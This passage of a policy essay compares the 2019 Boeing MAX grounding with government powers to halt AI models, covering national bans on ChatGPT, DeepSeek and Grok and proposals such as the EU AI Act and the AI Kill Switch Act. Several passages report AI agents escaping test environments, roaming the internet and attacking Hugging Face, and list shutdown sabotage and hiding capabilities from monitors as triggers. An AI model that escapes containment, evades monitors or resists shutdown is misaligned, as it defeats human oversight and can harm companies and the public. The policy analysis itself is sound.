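In 2019 foreign governments grounded the MAX while the US regulator defended it. In June 2026 the US government acted first and alone, before any known disaster, and foreign politicians complained about losing access. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

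On 5 June President Trump's administration directed its national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depended. A week later it made an American company do much the same to America's allies, which sharpened the complaint. At their summit in France that month, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models. A European Commission spokesman said any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners", according to an Al Jazeera report in the Grenada Chronicle.

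Foreign governments could complain but could not switch the models back on. American developers typically run their most capable models on computers in the United States, as Tech Policy Press explains, and users abroad only send requests to them. The FAA never had this much control over the MAX, which European airlines could have kept flying in Europe if EASA had allowed it. A government can halt an AI model worldwide more easily than an airliner if the developer keeps the weights private. It can't do this to a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run elsewhere.

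Five senators wrote to the administration that August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that there might have been real security concerns, but warned that sudden, unexplained halts would push customers and allies towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. The worry is still reasonable, because a business that loses one AI model can often start using another the same day, whereas an airline that wanted to leave Boeing in 2019 had to wait years for an Airbus.

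## Countries that blocked a foreign AI service: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The US government could take Fable 5 offline everywhere because its developer was American. Most governments can stop a foreign AI service only on their own territory, as China and Europe did with the MAX in 2019. Italy acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. South Korea had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, and in January 2026 three Asian countries blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. These governments moved about as fast as the aviation authorities had, but few other governments joined them.

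### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier ChatGPT had suffered a data breach involving users' details and conversations. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced false information about them, and did not check that users were at least 13.

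OpenAI itself cut off Italian users at once; the Garante did not block the website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported. People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

The Garante set nine conditions in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

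- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data
- let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account
- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible
- show the notice to Italian users before they registered or logged back in
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
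- let users object to training on their own conversations
- ask Italian users their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. It could return so soon because none of the seven conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model. The company mostly had to add notices, forms and an age question, which a child could get past by lying.

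OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also gave some information to users outside Europe, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Italy's ban therefore changed the service in other countries too, although the changes affected how OpenAI handled data more than what ChatGPT could do.

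No other European regulator blocked ChatGPT. Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force. Thirteen months later the task force published only preliminary views. By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In 2019, by contrast, EASA could ground the MAX for 32 countries with its own orders. Leaving ChatGPT available during an investigation also didn't risk a plane crash, as leaving the MAX in service did.

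### The fine that a court annulled

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not carrying out a required information campaign. The campaign was due after ChatGPT's return, when the Garante had less leverage. EASA had lost leverage in the same way over the sensor safeguard promised for the MAX.

A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, if a company has a base in one member state, that state's authority leads the company's cases that affect several countries. In February 2024 Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the court held that it should have handed over any case it had not yet decided, even one it had properly opened (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

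This arrangement gives Ireland a role somewhat like that of the state of design in aviation, but with more power over other countries. Foreign authorities followed the FAA by choice and could stop if they no longer trusted it. A European data protection authority has to hand over the case, although it may still impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. A developer also influences who regulates it by choosing where to open its European office.

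### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app soon reached the top of the American iPhone download chart. The Garante sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that EU data protection law did not apply to it, that it had never entered the Italian market, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

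In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante privacy, Italy's data protection authority, objected that DeepSeek stored personal data in China, had not properly explained how it used the data, and had no representative in the EU. The authority also noted that DeepSeek's website still worked. The order did not list conditions for DeepSeek's return.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not cut off Italian users. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the problem, but no Italian law required providers to block a service over privacy. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that there were laws requiring them to block illegal betting and pirated football.

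The ban was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market" is too strong, because officials at Italy's competition authority asked the chatbot how it was in December 2025 and quoted its reply in a formal decision. In that decision, the AGCM (2025) accepted DeepSeek's promise to warn users in Italian that its answers could be wrong, even though another Italian authority had banned the service.

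An aviation authority can ground an aircraft without this kind of cooperation, because it can close airports to the aircraft and revoke the airline's licence. To stop an online service whose owner refuses to obey, a government needs power over the networks that carry it, and even then people can use a VPN.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had more success with a more limited request. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while making improvements, and DeepSeek agreed, admitting that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, as Fortune (2025) reported. The app left Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The suspension applied only to new downloads, so existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open.

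The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed to Volcano, a subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance, without the users' consent. On 24 April it recommended that DeepSeek delete this data immediately, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted within 10 days, the recommendations would have the force of an official order, and the company would have to report its progress within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

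Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training. But the commission had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the data sent to Volcano, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The Asia Business Daily also reported that an official had said DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume. The FAA, by comparison, approved every part of the MAX repair before it let airlines carry passengers on the plane again.

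The Italian and Korean authorities had similar complaints about DeepSeek but got very different responses from the company. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and to DeepSeek's commercial interests. Korea also offered DeepSeek a way to return to the market, which Italy's order did not.

### Bans on government devices

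Many more governments stopped their own staff from using DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj list Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic, as well as several US federal departments and states. South Korea's four largest banking groups blocked it too, according to The Korea Times (2025).

Bans on DeepSeek on government devices spread partly because they were easy to impose and caused little disruption. A ministry can forbid an app on its computers without a new law or the developer's consent, and its staff can use another chatbot. Several countries that banned the MAX also gave up little, because none of their airlines flew it. But the device bans left the public free to use DeepSeek.

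DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, but its share of Western markets stayed low. Christakis and Raj attribute the low share to regulatory friction. That can be only part of the explanation, because the share was also low in Western countries that never blocked the service, where ChatGPT was already well established.

### Why published weights kept DeepSeek available

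DeepSeek runs a chatbot, but it also publishes the weights of its models under a licence that allows commercial use. Anyone with enough computing power can download its R1 model and run it without contacting DeepSeek. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from their own data centres in the week of the Italian ban.

The Garante's order applied to the two DeepSeek companies that ran the service. It did not prohibit Italian businesses from running R1 on their own computers, which would send no data to China. For a regulator worried about where data goes, running the published weights locally is therefore a reasonable alternative to the banned service.

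Downloaded copies would defeat a halt aimed at what the model can do. If R1 had turned out to be dangerously good at helping people build weapons, DeepSeek could have closed its website and deleted its own copy, but the downloaded copies would still have worked. A government could order cloud companies and download sites to remove the model, which would make it harder to find and more expensive to run. But it could not remove copies that people had already saved, or force their owners to install a repair. In 2019, by contrast, authorities knew where every MAX was, and the planes could not be copied like files.

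### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Regulators had already acted on Grok in August 2024, when Ireland's data protection authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X, Musk's social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. This came closer to halting development than any of the blocks did, but X could still train Grok on other data.

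Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 because of the images it was producing. People on X were asking it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines within a week. The British media regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month but did not block Grok.

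On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for users in any country. It is hard to say how much the three blocks contributed to this decision, because Ofcom had opened its investigation two days earlier and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok before the end of January, after the company promised or added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X made written commitments, and warned that it would block Grok again if X broke them. As with the MAX 9's door plugs, the problem affected only one part of the product, so the company could deal with it without replacing the rest. People could still reach Grok through a VPN while the blocks were in place.

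### Speed and reach compared with March 2019

| Halt | What stopped | What people could still use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | OpenAI's service to Italian users | ChatGPT through a VPN | 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | The app in Italian stores | The website, installed apps and copies of the model | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads of the app | The website, installed apps and copies of the model | 72 days |
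| Grok, Indonesia | Access to Grok | Grok through a VPN | 22 days |
| MAX, European Union | All passenger flights | Other aircraft | 687 days |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company, about as long as EASA took to ground the MAX after the second crash. But dozens of aviation authorities had acted within three days of that crash, whereas three countries blocked Grok within a week and no other country followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT. OpenAI and X extended their changes to other countries, so regulators there could get much of what they wanted without a ban.

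### What China and the United States could stop

China could ground a quarter of the world's MAX fleet because its airlines had bought the aircraft, but it has almost no comparable leverage over American AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their leading models in mainland China, so a Chinese ban would mostly affect people who already get round the restrictions. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft researchers who put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89 percent. That looks high, given the popularity of other Chinese chatbots, but on any plausible estimate the American share is small.

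The United States has somewhat more foreign AI use to stop. Americans can use DeepSeek's own service, and American companies build products on Chinese models with published weights. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Washington could forbid American companies to use such models, but the companies could switch to others, and the developers would lose little revenue because they give these models away.

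The United States has more control over chips. DeepSeek developed R1 on Nvidia chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with US export rules. Restricting chips can slow work on the next Chinese model and limit how many people a Chinese company can serve, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Europe can put more pressure on American developers than China can, because they have customers in Europe to lose. OpenAI changed its service across the continent after Italy blocked it for a month. DeepSeek, which had no office in Europe and less interest in the market, did not appoint the representative required by EU law until late May 2025.

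## Proposals for a power to halt AI, and the arguments over the aviation comparison

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to request that a developer take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. The EU created this power specifically for AI models, whereas Italy's privacy orders and the American export controls of June 2026 relied on laws with other purposes. Legislators, researchers and AI developers have proposed other ways to halt a model. Most would stop people from using it, as a grounding does with an aircraft. A few would also apply to the development of new models, though no aviation authority tried to stop the development of new aircraft in 2019.

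### Europe's power to withdraw a model

*Article 93* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, currently lets the European Commission ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A request for withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

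The Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but a company with many European customers might find the fine cheaper than a long withdrawal.

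The European Commission says it will try informal talks first. If a developer offers in a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. EASA could have used such a power to enforce Boeing's promise of a sensor safeguard for the MAX. But Article 93 does not set out how a withdrawn model could return to the market.

This power covers how a model is used. Developers must tell the Commission when they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess its risks. But a developer could withdraw a finished model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and continue training the next one.

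### American proposals to block or shut down a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a power to halt AI models two days before the US government halted two of Anthropic's. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the most advanced models with aircraft, cars and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants outside experts to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed".

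In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research is not on that list.

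The word "imminent" could make a halt harder to justify. In March 2019, FAA staff had produced estimates of the MAX's risk that differed enormously, and officials who believed the lower one could have said that no crash was imminent. Officials would also have struggled to justify grounding the 787 in 2013, before anyone had died. But a strict threshold might have spared Anthropic's customers the June shutdown, and it gives officials less scope to punish a company they dislike.

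Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want to give the power to the secretary of homeland security. They introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary could order any of these steps after one of the following incidents:

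- An AI system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the people monitoring it.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company with the bill's minimum annual AI revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning tens of billions a year could pay for a while, but the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

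Lieu argues that in June the government had no option between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". Under his bill, officials writing the rules would have to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users back to an earlier version, as Airbus did with the A320's software. But the bill would probably not have covered the June case, because a reported jailbreak isn't among the incidents that allow an order. The bill also sets no test for ending a halt. The secretary would have to explain the order to Congress but would not have to tell the company how to get the halt lifted.

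Neither the Anthropic draft nor the AI Kill Switch Act is law. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Proposals that reach development

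*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way to halt AI development. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would study the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. Under the voluntary versions, competitors who agree to stop work together may be breaking antitrust law.

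OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so each limit would be a minimum score. OpenAI calculates the score after the first stage of training, so a limit would restrict development as well as use. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should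 be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he considers perplexity a poor basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by being rewarded for success. Developers could also game the score, or respect the limit while using more reinforcement learning to make the model more capable without changing its score. This is a serious flaw, though Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist behind the idea, proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

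Robert Trager and colleagues used civil aviation as one of their models in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government holds its AI developers to agreed standards. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation would put pressure on governments to supervise their developers, but would not halt any model itself. Its certification could cover AI development if the agreed standards did.

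| Law or proposal | What it halts | Who decides | On what evidence | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use, in the EU | European Commission | Whatever makes withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" | No set procedure |
| Amodei's June proposal | Use | US government | Outside tests for four dangers | The model meets the safety standard |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use | Secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already happened | No set test |
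| Trager and colleagues | Use or development, depending on the standards | An international body and its members | A country's poor supervision of its developers | The country regains its certificate |
| Alaga and Schuett | Development | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Failed tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers meet safety thresholds |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Development | Not stated | Perplexity and other measurements | The developer shows adequate safeguards |

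### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Aviation offers a precedent for stopping a product before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The FAA did this with the 787 in 2013, and EASA did it with the MAX. The manufacturer then has to show that the product is safe, while passengers fly on other aircraft. Requiring the developer to show safety suits AI well, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than any regulator does.

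Aviation never had a fixed rule that aircraft must be grounded before the cause of a crash is known, or the FAA would not have waited three days in March 2019. An AI law would have to state such a rule. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close, because the secretary would need to show that a system's behaviour had caused the harm, but not why the system had behaved that way. Under that standard, the Lion Air crash alone would have justified an order. The Anthropic draft is nearer to the FAA's approach, because it requires someone to establish first that a disaster is imminent.

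### Access to markets

In 2019 even small countries had some power over Boeing, because each ban made the MAX less useful elsewhere. Trager and colleagues try to recreate that effect for AI with their proposed import rules. A developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers, and so would any manufacturer there that relied on its models.

The scheme would also spare governments the awkward step of accusing another country of poor standards, which the American court required in the DC-10 case. An international body could make that judgment routinely.

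Enforcement would be much harder than in aviation. Airport staff can recognise a 737, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The scheme would also be weak if the United States or China stayed outside, because members would have to give up a great deal of trade to enforce their own rules. Controls on chips look more practical, because few companies make the most advanced ones and officials can see where shipments go.

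### What there is to certify

An aviation authority certifies an aircraft for a defined job within set limits of speed, altitude and weight. People use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything and keep finding new uses after its release, so no set of tests could show that it was safe for all of them.

Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by testing for particular dangers instead of approving uses. A halt requires even less, because the authority needs evidence of only one unacceptable danger. But testers find only what they think to look for. Amodei admits that when Anthropic has used fixed lists of safety requirements, unimportant items have repeatedly taken up most of the effort while some of the largest risks were not on the list. Having a defined product to assess doesn't remove this difficulty either. The MAX was a defined product, and the FAA still approved MCAS without understanding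 what it could do.

### Finding and repairing the fault

Crash investigators can usually trace an accident to a part, a procedure or a decision, but a trained neural network may have no faulty part. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do. If nobody can explain why a model misbehaved, it is hard to know whether its developer has fixed the problem.

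AI investigators do have some advantages over air crash investigators. They can run the same model thousands of times, whereas air crash investigators cannot fly the crashed aircraft again. The AI Kill Switch Act would help them by requiring a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

A product can also return to use before anyone knows the cause of the failure if something else contains the danger. Boeing put the 787's battery in a steel enclosure, and Anthropic put a new classifier in front of Fable 5. But a capable AI agent, unlike a battery, can look for a way past its barrier. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then roamed the internet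 for four days. A barrier is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a capable AI agent than for a battery, unless testers have let the agent try hard to get past it.

### Published weights

The EU's power to "recall" a model has little effect once people have downloaded its weights, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights, though it might cover a large cloud company that ran those weights for customers.

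The best answer is to test a model before its developer publishes it. Amodei's proposal would require this for models above the computing threshold, but it would not cover foreign developers outside the law's reach.

### Giving rivals a lead

Amodei (2026) objects to a general pause mainly because of rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow it down, with legal "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors. OpenAI has a similar worry about competing companies. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

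This objection is reasonable against a long halt of development by one company or country, but weak against halting the use of a single faulty model. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and kept selling its other models. Rivals also don't have to trust each other to take a dangerous product out of use. China and the United States grounded the MAX without any agreement, because each was protecting its own passengers.

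Halting development is harder because a country that secretly kept training could gain a lead, and the others might not find out. Amodei notes that the American and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June OpenAI suggested a much stronger measure, an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

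Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the people making these proposals. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower race, and the leader has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current order. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's plan. Their support makes it look less like a trick to hold Anthropic's lead, but doesn't settle Karpf's main question, whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

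### Danger before release

Halting public use would not have stopped the agents that in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the whole internet. Agents have already broken out and attacked real companies, though this forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and others may find it far-fetched.

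The AI Kill Switch Act is badly suited to this danger because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately probe a model for flaws. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes that environment. Congress would do better to specify in the bill whether it does.

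Aviation authorities also control test flights, which the comparison with a grounding tends to obscure. A manufacturer needs an authority's permission even to fly a prototype, and Boeing needed the FAA's permission for test flights during the MAX grounding. The equivalent for AI would be to require a developer to hold a licence to run a very capable model inside the company. This would be difficult to enforce because outsiders can't see a model running in its developer's own data centre the way they can see a prototype take off.

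Amodei makes a milder proposal, in which each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could watch how it trained and tested its models. He compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check and report, and someone else would still need the power to stop the work.

### Whether a disaster would bring agreement

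The second MAX crash united governments, but a small AI disaster might not do the same before a large one happened. People recognise an event as a warning only if they already have some idea what it would mean and what they should do about it. Otherwise they may blame something else, argue about whether it counts, or get used to it. An accident caused by an AI system could at first look like an ordinary software fault or a human attack.

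The history of the MAX supports this worry. No authority grounded the aircraft after the Lion Air crash. Authorities grounded it after the second crash because that crash looked like the first, and because every authority already had the legal power to ground aircraft and knew how to use it.

AI had its own warning in July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development afterward. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI, but Congress still has not passed a law giving anyone the power to halt a model. As Amodei says, the incident was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

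Governments could rely less on a shocking event to prompt a halt if they decided in advance which incidents should lead to one, and the list in the AI Kill Switch Act is a start. Officials would also need to know when those incidents happen. Another bill by Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

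### Who would do the checking

The MAX is also a warning to anyone who wants an FAA for AI, because the FAA had all the legal power that Amodei asks for and still let Boeing's employees do most of the certification.

The Anthropic draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still know that a developer could hire someone else next time, so they might feel the same pressure as Boeing's authorized representatives. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators and charging developers for them.

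The draft improves on the FAA's system in one way, by requiring evaluators who found an imminent danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Under the FAA's system, some of Boeing's representatives knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS, but apparently nobody told the FAA.

A report is useful only if someone in government can understand it, and the FAA had too few specialists to judge Boeing's work on MCAS. Amodei would allow a government agency to do the testing instead of private firms, which would remove the worry about repeat business. But that agency would need more experts than one that only read reports, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it was testing.
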